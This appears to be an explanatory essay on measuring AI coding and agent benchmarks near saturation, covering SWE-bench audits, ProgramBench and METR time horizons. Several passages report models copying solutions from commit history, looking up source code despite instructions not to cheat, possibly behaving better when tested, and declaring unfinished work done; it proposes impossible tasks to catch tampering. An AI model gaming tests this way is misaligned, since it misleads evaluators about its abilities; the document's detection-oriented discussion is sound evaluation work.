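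Easy tasks also make the gaps between scores look smaller. If the toy suite of 100 tasks gains 400 more that both systems solve, A's score rises to 92.0% and B's to 90.8%, and the gap shrinks from 6 points to 1.2.

The added tasks provide no evidence about whether A is stronger than B, since both systems solve them all. They do make the estimate of A's average on the larger suite's mix of tasks about four times as precise, because the standard error falls from 4.9 points to 1.2. Readers who see "92.0%, plus or minus 1.2" may wrongly assume that the comparison between A and B is more precise too.

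A perfect score also creates false precision. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero for a system that passes 40 out of 40 easy tasks, but a system with a 7% failure rate would do this about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate of 3% or more with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need 99 successes in a row, which even a system with a 99% success rate would achieve only 37% of the time.

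Evaluators can avoid compressing the main score by reporting the easy band separately. Reporting failure rates instead of success rates also helps, because scores of 97% and 99% look similar even though the first system fails three times as often as the second.

### Learning from how systems solve easy tasks

When two systems both solve a task, one might find the bug immediately while the other tries six wrong fixes first. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether such differences can predict performance on harder tasks. It uses transcripts, which record a model's reasoning, its messages, and the commands it runs and their results.

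The study simulates saturation with past results. It groups models by the half-year in which they were released and uses each group to predict the abilities of the next. Tasks that the three strongest earlier models all solved form the saturated set, and the rest form the harder set. The study measures each model's ability on the harder set with item response theory, then tries to predict it using only transcripts of correct solutions from the saturated set. Because these transcripts are all successes, the prediction cannot rely on pass rates.

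The most accurate method was pairwise judging. A language model reads two correct transcripts for the same task and chooses the one it thinks came from the more capable model. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, to reduce bias towards the first or second transcript. Comparisons between earlier models of known ability show how often the judge prefers the stronger model for a given difference in ability. This relationship makes it possible to estimate a new model's ability from its wins and losses against the earlier ones.

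Across 16 models and four subjects, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline, which uses only scores on the saturated set. The improvement was largest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14. The coding tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and AgentBench OS, a suite of operating-system tasks. Taking square roots of the coding figures gives typical errors of about 1.5 units of ability for the baseline and 0.4 for pairwise judging. If a system really has a 50% chance of solving a task with a discrimination of 1, overestimating its ability by 1.5 units would put that chance at about 82%, and overestimating it by 0.4 would put it at about 60%.

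The 5.3-fold reduction is partly due to a weak baseline, which gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models and so misses any progress since then. A baseline that extended the recent trend would probably have done better. The saturated set also includes tasks that some weaker models failed. When the researchers kept only the tasks that every model solved, pairwise judging's error rose from 19% of the baseline's error to 49%. In coding it rose from 7% to 19%, which is still a large improvement on the baseline.

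Companies often hide their models' reasoning, which could make the method less useful. In a smaller sample of coding tasks, removing the reasoning from transcripts raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62, while removing commands and their results made almost no difference. Even without reasoning, judging beat the baseline for all six closed-source models that the researchers tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year's models, but about $6 was enough to beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity.

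The method failed in early 2025, when the new group included the study's first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In mathematics, the judge underestimated these models by 2.1 to 3.0 units of ability. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models but only 0.24 for the three others. Hiding the reasoning text reduced their error only to 3.37, so transcript length explains at most part of the error. The coding predictions begin in late 2025, after reasoning models had become common, so they have not been tested on a similar change. Evaluators therefore still need harder tasks, both to measure the earlier models that the method relies on and to check its predictions when models change.

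## Tasks that no system solves: hard, broken or out of budget

Harder tasks can separate systems that all score near the top of a suite, but only once some of those systems solve them. Until then, every system scores zero on these tasks, and a faulty task gives the same result as a difficult one.

| Cause of the zeros | Example | How an evaluator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The task is beyond the systems' ability | A contest problem defeats nearly every human contestant | A person solves it under the same conditions |
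| The instructions omit or contradict a requirement | The instructions ask for one space and the tests expect two | A reviewer compares the instructions with the tests |
| The grader rejects correct solutions | The tests call a function by a name that a correct fix need not use | A reviewer reads the failed solutions |
| The system runs out of time, steps or tokens | A run ends halfway through a repair | The evaluator raises the limit |
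| There were too few runs | A system with a 10% chance gets five attempts | The evaluator makes more runs |

Budget limits are easy to overlook because a run that hits one looks like any other failure in the results table. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and models' scores rose significantly, which means some of the earlier failures came from the set-up.

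A system may not use all of a generous limit. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) gave nine models six hours and 1,000 steps to rebuild each program. Only 1.9% of the 1,800 runs ran out of time and one ran out of steps, so they concluded that the limits did not hold the models back. That is fair for most of the models, but Claude Opus 4.6 ran out of time on 29 of its 200 tasks. GPT-5.4, by contrast, typically submitted its work after only 17 commands, and might have done better with a scaffold that made it keep testing.

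### What zero successes show

If a system has a chance p of solving a task, it fails all of n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its pass rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With any higher pass rate, the system would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of evaluations.

| Runs, all of them failures | 95% upper bound on the pass rate |
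|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If a system fails all n runs of a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n when n is above about 30. With only eight runs, the exact bound is 31%, so the system might still solve the task nearly a third of the time. Even 64 failures don't show that a task is impossible. Codex had a 0.005 chance per run of solving HumanEval's letter-shuffling problem, so it would fail 64 runs in a row about 73% of the time.

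The bound applies only to a task that the evaluator picked before the runs. If a system has a 31% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and makes eight runs on each, it will fail all eight runs on about five of them by chance. An evaluator who picks out the tasks with no successes after the runs will select those five.

When several systems fail a task, their failures limit only their average chance of solving it. The ten leading public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all from 2025 or earlier, failed the same 51 tasks with one run each. On each task, ten failures put the upper bound on the systems' average pass rate at 26%, but any one system could have a much higher pass rate.

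A task that no system solves also has no finite difficulty in item response theory, as with the unsolved Cybench tasks. Liu and colleagues, who audited the SWE-bench leaderboard, left 32 of the 500 tasks out of their model because either all 134 submissions solved the task or none did. The weakest submission solved only two tasks, so at least 30 of the 32 were solved by none.

The failures do give a lower bound on the task's difficulty. Converted to the difficulty scale, the upper bounds on the pass rate put the task at least 0.8 units above the system's ability after eight failures and at least 3.0 units above it after 64.

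To get a single difficulty estimate, the evaluator needs a prior, an assumption about how likely each difficulty is before seeing the results. Suppose a system with an ability of 0 fails a task eight times, and the evaluator assumes that difficulties follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable difficulty is then 1.5, which gives the system a 19% chance of solving the task. With a standard deviation of 3, the most probable difficulty is 3.1, and the chance is 4%. Only the prior differs between the two cases, so anyone who publishes a difficulty for an unsolved task should publish the prior with it. If the task is broken, neither estimate measures how hard the programming is.

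### Why broken tasks build up among the failures

As systems improve, they fail fewer of the sound tasks, but they go on failing the ones that nobody can pass. Let b be the share of a suite's tasks that are broken in this way, and s the share of sound tasks that a system solves. Then

broken share of failures = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − s))

The table uses a suite in which 5% of tasks are broken.

| Sound tasks solved | Score on the suite | Broken share of failures |
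|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 21% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

If 50 of 1,000 tasks are broken, a system that solves 80% of the other 950 fails 190 sound tasks and 240 tasks in all, so about a fifth of its failures come from broken tasks. A system that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails only about 48 of them, so the 50 broken tasks make up just over half of its failures. A designer who collects tasks because models fail them will therefore collect broken ones too.

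### OpenAI's two audits

In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

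In 49 of the 82 faulty tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution does not need. The tests for one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the instructions, so a solution that gives the function another name fails with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the instructions did not describe. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, describes one bug in a function, but the original developers fixed three at once and the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

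The 59.4% figure is the share of broken tasks among the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI audited. OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 struggled with, where broken tasks are concentrated. The 82 broken tasks it found are 16.4% of the full suite of 500, and the audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently.

In its broader July audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI screened all 731 public tasks with an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, running tests and exploring the repository to see whether nearby code resolved an apparent ambiguity. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the suite. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they consulted the filter's analysis, and this review found 249 broken tasks,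 or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts exclude any broken tasks among them.

Besides overly strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found misleading instructions and tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions call for a single space while a hidden test expects two, so a system that follows the instructions fails.

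### Why scores have passed the apparent limits

If no system could pass a broken task, scores could not exceed about 84% on SWE-bench Verified or 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 5 had passed the first limit by September, with a score of 97.0% (485 of 500 tasks), according to the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Vals AI, a company that tests models. OpenAI had reported flaws in 82 of the tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of those. The limit had looked real earlier, when the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the February audit. Vals AI has since retired the suite as saturated.

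The top score on SWE-Bench Pro was already 80.3% when OpenAI published its audit. Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9% in a collection of scores from different AI companies. It also lists the best result on Scale AI's own standardised set-up, 61.5% by Muse Spark 1.1. Both the model and the scaffold differ between these two results, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone.

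Thin tests explain part of the excess on SWE-Bench Pro, since they raise scores rather than lower them. The engineers chose thin tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the suite. If all of those tasks can be passed, the limit implied by the engineers' count rises from 66% to about 75%. A score of 80.3% is still about 36 tasks above that limit.

Training data can also supply requirements that the instructions leave out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and placed it in about the right version of Django, so this information evidently came from training. OpenAI also had GPT-5 probe three other models for memorised material, and GPT-5 found some in all three. Gemini 3 Flash, given only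 the identifier of the username task django-11099, reproduced details of the bug report and the exact two-line fix. A system can also find a solution during the run. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history.

The score may also have more innocent explanations. A strong programmer may guess a missing function name from the conventions of the surrounding code, and the reviewers may have been too quick to call some tasks impossible. Good guessing and memory can both raise the score, so 97.0% doesn't show that the flawed tasks were sound.

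### Were the shared failures hard or broken?

Liu and colleagues took a more favourable view of the tasks that the leading submissions failed. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024 had estimated how long each task would take. Of the 285 tasks that all top ten submissions solved, the developers expected 49% to take less than 15 minutes and none to take more than four hours. Of the 51 tasks that all ten failed, they expected only 14% to take less than 15 minutes and 33% to take more than an hour. Liu and colleagues argue that if the 51 tasks were simply defective, developers who had never seen the systems' results would have had no reason to rate them as harder.

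This is good evidence that some of the 51 were hard, but it is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because the two studies examined different sets of tasks and either set can contain both hard and broken ones. The effort estimates also give a rough limit on how many of the 51 could be broken. Across the whole suite, 39% of tasks have an estimate of less than 15 minutes. If faults were equally common in short and long tasks, 39% of the broken tasks would be short too. Only about seven of the 51 are short, so at most about 18 could be broken, or a third of the set.

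The assumption behind that figure is questionable. A larger fix gives the tests more function names and incidental changes to depend on, so faults may be more common in long tasks. If so, well over a third of the 51 tasks could be broken, and the group would still look harder on average.

Later results suggest that models now fail for different reasons. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in the whole suite, so it passed at least 36 of the 51. In Vals AI's breakdown by the same effort estimates, Grok 4, an older model, solved 76% of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 52% of those at 15 minutes to an hour, and 17% of those at one to four hours. The August 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 45 tasks estimated at over an hour, and its 18 failures were all on shorter tasks. Its failures no longer increase with estimated effort, as one would expect if most of the remaining failures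 come from faulty tasks or bad luck.

### What an unsolved band is worth

Unsolved tasks are useful as headroom if stronger systems will eventually solve them, so it helps to have outside evidence that they can be solved. Programming contests provide some. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) collects 584 contest problems that expert testers had vetted before the contests. Most contest problems have an Elo rating, and a contestant with the same rating as a problem has a 50% chance of solving it. The hard tier contains problems rated above 3,000, which more than 99.9% of participants fail to solve.

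In June 2025, all 20 models that the team listed scored 0% on the hard tier, working without external tools. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 53.5% of the medium problems and 83.1% of the easy ones, for an overall rating of 2,116. By the standard Elo formula, its chance on a problem rated 3,000 was

1 / (1 + 10^((3000 − 2116)/400)) ≈ 0.6%

and its chance on the rest of the tier was lower still. The zero was therefore predictable from the easier problems and added little to what they had shown. The tier was valuable for measuring later systems. A system rated about 2,620 would have a 10% chance on a problem rated 3,000, so the easiest problems in the tier start to be informative at around that level. All 20 models are now old, and their zeros are no guide to what current systems can do.

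Less outside evidence supported ProgramBench's headroom. In each task, a system gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, plus the documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. A system solves a task only if its version passes every hidden test, and a task typically has 770.

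When Yang and colleagues released the suite in May 2026, none of the nine models they tested had solved any task. Each model attempted each of the 200 tasks once, so the 95% upper bound on any one model's score was 1.5%. The evidence about any single task was much weaker, since nine failures are compatible with an average pass rate of up to 28%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs cost $27.09 per task, or about $5,400 for the suite.

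The first success came within about a week, as John Yang confirmed in an interview with Snorkel AI. Lieret (2026), another of the suite's creators, reported on 12 May that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at its two highest effort settings, once in C and once in Python. This success was worth half a percentage point on the suite, but it was better evidence that the format was workable than all the failures were.

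It is disputed whether every ProgramBench task is possible. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* (2026), a blog post, objects that the tests can cover behaviour that a system has no reasonable way to discover. In its example, the tests for seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, use two subcommands that the supplied documentation omits. Yang and colleagues address the general worry in their paper. They point out that a system can run the original program to see how it responds to any command, and report that an audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented option. The seqtk example contradicts that audit. Being able to run the program doesn't resolve the problem either, because a system has to guess that a command exists before it can try it.

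The reference program fails about 10% of the tests listed for one task, but the suite marks those tests as ignored, so they don't affect the score. This makes the objection, raised in a reader's comment under the post, less serious. The failures show how often the AI that wrote the tests made mistakes, and checking the tests against the reference program at least caught these.

### What partial credit adds

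All-or-nothing grading is severe with so many tests. If a rebuilt program had an independent 99% chance of passing each of 770 tests, it would pass them all about once in 2,300 attempts, and at 99.9% it would do so 46% of the time. Real tests are not independent, since one bug can break dozens of them, but a pass/fail score can still stay at zero while the programs improve a great deal.

Yang and colleagues therefore also report how many tasks each model nearly solves. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of tasks, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other six models reached that level on none. This measure does little to rank the top two models, which nearly solved six and five tasks.

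The share of tests passed on each task shows differences in difficulty that pass/fail grading hides by marking all these tasks as unsolved. All nine models tended to do better on small utilities, such as the search tool fzf, than on FFmpeg or PHP, and their scores put the tasks in broadly the same order. Partial credit also limits the effect of a bad test. The undocumented seqtk commands make that task impossible under all-or-nothing grading, but under partial credit a system loses only the points for the tests that use them.

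The drawback is that the share of tests passed can misrepresent how much of the program works. Suppose 600 of a program's 770 tests concern how it reads its options. A rebuild that handles the options perfectly and does nothing else would pass 78% of the tests. Yang and colleagues warn that even one failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw, and they recommend the measure only for comparing models with one another. Tests can also be too easy. Before the team added an automatic check for weak tests, a dummy program that did nothing useful passed 18.5% of the tests on average. The check cut this to 3.7%, and the team then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed.

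Removing duplicate tests also helps. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks in the same format, merges tests that cover the same behaviour so that a system earns credit for it only once. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests weighting tests by importance, much as ExpertCrowd-SWE weights its criteria.

### How to check a task that nobody has solved

The usual first check is to run the reference solution through the grader, but this can show only that some solution passes. The Pylint reference solution passes because its tests use the name `get_annotation`, which came from that solution.

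Checking whether the instructions are sufficient requires someone who has never seen the reference solution to attempt the task with only what a system would get. One honest success shows that the instructions, environment, grader and time limit can work together. A failure is much weaker evidence, because by the formula for zero successes, two failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%. Human attempts also become very expensive for long tasks. One commenter on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* asks how people would score on the suite, and points out that a zero for models would mean little if people scored zero too. Designers who can't afford to test every task could at least test a random sample of the unsolved ones.

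The grader should accept any solution that does what the instructions ask. ProgramBench's tests check only a program's external behavior, such as its output and the files it creates, so a system can choose its own language and structure. GPT-5.5's solutions in C and Python show that this works in practice. Such tests can still be too strict if they require output that depends on internal details, such as how a program rounds numbers. Yang and colleagues looked for this problem and found five tasks where it could arise, but no tests that caused it. Tests can also be too loose. ProgramBench's tests for Doxygen, a documentation tool, exercise only 13% of its code, so a version with serious gaps might pass.

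Loose tests are a reason to audit successes as well as failures. Suppose a system passes 80 of 100 tasks, and reviewers who read only its 20 failures find that eight of those tasks are broken. They would correct its score to 80 out of 92, or 87%. But if eight of the passes were incomplete fixes, the right score would be 72 out of 92, or 78%, which is below the original 80%. Reviewing only failures can only raise a score. OpenAI's February audit had this limitation because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed, whereas the July audit also looked for tests that accepted bad solutions.

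Vetto combines several of these safeguards. It accepts a test only if the reference program passes it and a dummy program fails it. AI agents look for leaked information in the environment and try to earn credit without doing the work. Human reviewers make the final decision on each task.

### Deliberately impossible tasks

Impossible tasks can be useful if the evaluator knows which ones they are. For instance, a designer can write a few tasks in which a hidden test calls a function named with a random string of eight letters that appears nowhere in the instructions or environment. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a system that passes has almost certainly seen the tests, interfered with them or found a fault in the grader. OpenAI's 31 nearly impossible tasks accidentally served a similar purpose when GPT-5.2 solved them.

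Impossible tasks make cheating somewhat easier to spot, because a pass is suspicious even before anyone reads the transcript, although someone still has to work out how it happened. Transcripts alone can be hard to judge. When Yang and colleagues gave models internet access on ProgramBench and told them not to cheat, nine AI judges read each transcript and decided by majority vote whether the model had cheated. They concluded that the three stronger models had cheated on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the source code, but the judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks.

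These tasks have to stay out of the main score, because they would only lower the maximum, and their results need cautious reading. If a system fails all ten of ten impossible tasks, the 95% upper bound on its rate of cheating to pass such tasks is still 26%. A system that detects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in real use. Recording what the system does when it fails is also worthwhile, because a system that reports missing requirements is more useful to a programmer than one that invents an answer and declares the job done.

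## Estimating ability when a system outgrows the hardest tasks

A system that solves every task has no finite ability estimate, just as an unsolved task has no finite difficulty estimate. The ability estimate becomes unreliable well before that point, because too few tasks are hard enough to show where the system starts to fail. METR's time horizon is a good example because METR publishes its data, and both its staff and outside researchers have tested how much the results depend on the method.

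### The time-horizon model

METR expresses a system's ability as a task length. The 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the system has an even chance of solving. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the system works. METR reports that systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR fits a separate curve to each system's results:

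P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here P is the chance that the system solves a task, t is the task's human time, h is the system's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the two-parameter model with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that each system, rather than each task, has its own steepness.

To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. Then exp(−β(log h − log t)) must equal 1/4, and solving for t gives

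80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, correspond to a 50% horizon, h, of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is then 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) hours, or about 1 hour 11 minutes. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

A 99% horizon uses 1/99 in place of 1/4, which gives about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them accurately would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

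### Why the suite needs tasks on both sides of the horizon

Suppose a system solves 90% of the tasks that take people one hour, and the suite's longest tasks are 20 that take people four hours. The evaluator draws a curve through the pass rates for these two groups and reads off the task length at which it reaches 50%.

| Four-hour tasks solved | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 16 hours |
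| 16 of 20 | 43 hours |
| 17 of 20 | about 720 hours |

Two extra successes raise the estimated horizon from two working days to 18 working weeks. The fitted curve reaches 50% far beyond the longest task, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the slope, and 20 tasks are too few to measure the slope well.

Now suppose the evaluator adds 20 tasks that take 16 hours. The system solves 15 of the four-hour tasks and 10 of the new ones, so its horizon is 16 hours. One more success on the new tasks would raise the estimate to only about 22 hours, and one fewer would lower it to about 13. The harder tasks help because the system fails many of them, which puts an upper limit on the estimate of its ability.

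METR's suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. As a result, according to METR's Joel Becker, adding or removing a single task could have changed the model's estimated horizon from 14.5 hours to something like eight or 20 (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR later corrected the estimate to 12 hours. Its 95% confidence interval is 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite has far fewer tasks that could rule out a long horizon than tasks that rule out a short one.

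In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

The interval for Claude Mythos Preview lies entirely within the one for Claude Opus 4.6, but this does not show that the models are equally strong. METR calculates each interval separately, but both models attempted the same tasks, so an evaluator could make a paired comparison by bootstrapping the ratio of their horizons.

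### How the analysis affects the estimate

In its March 2026 note, METR tested how much reasonable changes to the analysis would affect its results. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and was therefore the most sensitive to these changes.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Original estimate, with the regularisation error | 14.5 hours |
| Corrected estimate | 12 hours |
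| All task lengths capped at eight hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all systems | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Public tasks removed | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Public tasks removed and adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The regularisation error was a penalty on β² that METR had left in its fitting procedure. Statisticians use such penalties to prevent extreme estimates, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. Because a fitted curve has to stay close to most of the data, flattening it moves the 50% point further away from that data. The penalty therefore made horizons too long for strong systems, whose 50% points lie to the right of most of the data, among the longest tasks, and too short for weak systems, whose 50% points lie to the left.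 Removing it reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Failures on very short tasks also flatten the curve. METR tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as solved. Although this could only improve Claude Opus 4.6's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to just over two hours. The table shows the chances of success that each pair of horizons implies.

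| Human time | Actual results (h = 12 hours, β ≈ 0.6) | Short tasks counted as solved (h = 9 hours, β ≈ 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 81% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

Under the steeper curve, the chance of failing a one-minute task is about one in 400, compared with one in 53 under the shallower curve. Even a few such failures make the steeper curve a poor fit, so the fitting procedure selects the shallower one, which also predicts more success on 30-hour tasks. A careless mistake on a trivial task can thus raise a system's estimated success rate on very long tasks. Adding many tasks longer than 30 hours to the suite would limit this effect.

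METR tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. Some allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, for example by multiplying every predicted chance of success by 0.995. Others use a curve that approaches 100% more slowly, or give improbable results less weight. Across the methods, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two. METR then left out each family of similar tasks in turn and used each method to predict the results on it. The most accurate method used the ordinary logistic curve with one slope for all systems, which gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. This is a good reason to prefer a shared slope within the suite's range, but no such test can show which curve is right for tasks longer than any in the suite.

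Removing the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, had a larger effect. It lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks. On four of these, Claude Opus 4.5 had pass rates of 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. They are optimisation tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation in general. METR therefore thinks that the successes were probably genuine and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Near the suite's upper limit, a 12-hour horizon can thus partly reflect one particular skill.

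Errors in the human times also bias the estimate, and most individual timings are accurate only to within a factor of about three. The tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. If a task listed at 20 hours really takes eight, a system that solves it gets too much credit. Random errors also mix easier and harder tasks at every listed length, so success rates fall more gradually than they should as listed length increases. As with the regularisation error, the shallower curve raises the 50% horizons of the strongest systems and lowers 80% horizons.

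One crude check is to treat every task length above eight hours as exactly eight. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%, and some still exceeded eight hours, so gross overestimates of the longest tasks' lengths can't be the main reason for the high figures. METR also used SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizon changes, and extends that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6 the result was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the ordinary estimate. METR regards this as a rough indication, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

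The reductions overlap, so they should not be added. With the shared slope, for example, the noise adjustment lowered the horizon by only 6%, probably because much of the effect of noise comes through the slope. Four curves gave horizons between about 8 hours 20 minutes and 12 hours before the adjustment, and between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes after it.

Some corrections raise the horizon. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, and those who gave up might have needed much longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The evidence therefore doesn't support replacing 12 hours with any single lower figure.

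### Adding longer tasks

In spring 2026, critics urged METR to address its shortage of long tasks by adding ones that take people from 16 hours to five days, and argued that it could afford to. METR staff agreed that the shortage was a real problem and said they were working on it, but added that long tasks are hard to make for reasons other than money.

Timing people on such long tasks would still be expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. METR typically seeks about four attempts per task, and at four attempts each, twenty such tasks would cost at least $640,000. Failed attempts would provide no usable completion times. METR would also have to find experienced programmers who could set aside a month. Of the 31 tasks in the current suite estimated to take eight hours or more, only five have measured human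 times.

Combining short tasks is also not enough to make a long one. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. It wants tasks whose steps depend on one another. Few real projects that take weeks are self-contained enough to grade automatically.

New tasks can become too easy before they are ready. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31, in a revision that brought the suite to 228 tasks. Soon afterwards, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. If horizons double every four months, raising the longest task from 30 hours to 160 would keep the suite useful for only about ten more months. Part of that time would pass while METR was still writing and timing the tasks.

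MirrorCode, a suite that Epoch AI developed with METR, faced this difficulty. In its tasks, systems reimplement existing software. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, and believed this would take a human engineer weeks. METR staff said systems already seemed to have partly saturated MirrorCode during its development, and that its tasks were less representative than those in METR's existing suite. One likely reason is that an existing program defines what every feature of the copy should do, whereas in most long projects people have to work that out as they go.

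A single success on a task that takes weeks is consistent with a 12-hour horizon. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, extended to an 80-hour task, gives the model a 24% chance of success. To show that its horizon was 80 hours, the model would have to solve about half of a varied set of such tasks.

METR eventually added longer tasks. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evidence from tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete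 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Longer tasks have thus extended the range that METR can measure, as its critics hoped. The results also support METR's doubts about how much such tasks can represent. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A working-week horizon on tasks with checkable answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a week of work that depends on judgement.

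### Claims that the evidence can support

When a system nears the limit of what a suite can measure, the safest claim about its time horizon is a lower bound. For Claude Mythos Preview, that bound is 8.5 hours, the lower end of the 95% interval. The phrase "at least 16 hours" describes the best estimate, though it sounds like a lower bound, and the data are compatible with a horizon little more than half as long. The upper end of the interval, 55 hours, is well beyond the longest task, so it relies on the curve continuing in the same way beyond the tested range.

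Results on the longest tasks alone would provide a simpler check, since they don't depend on a curve. Suppose a system attempts five tasks that take about 16 hours and solves them all. If the tasks are independent, the 95% lower bound on its success rate for such tasks is 0.05^(1/5), or 55%, which just supports a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. If it solves only four, the bound drops to 34%, which no longer supports that claim.

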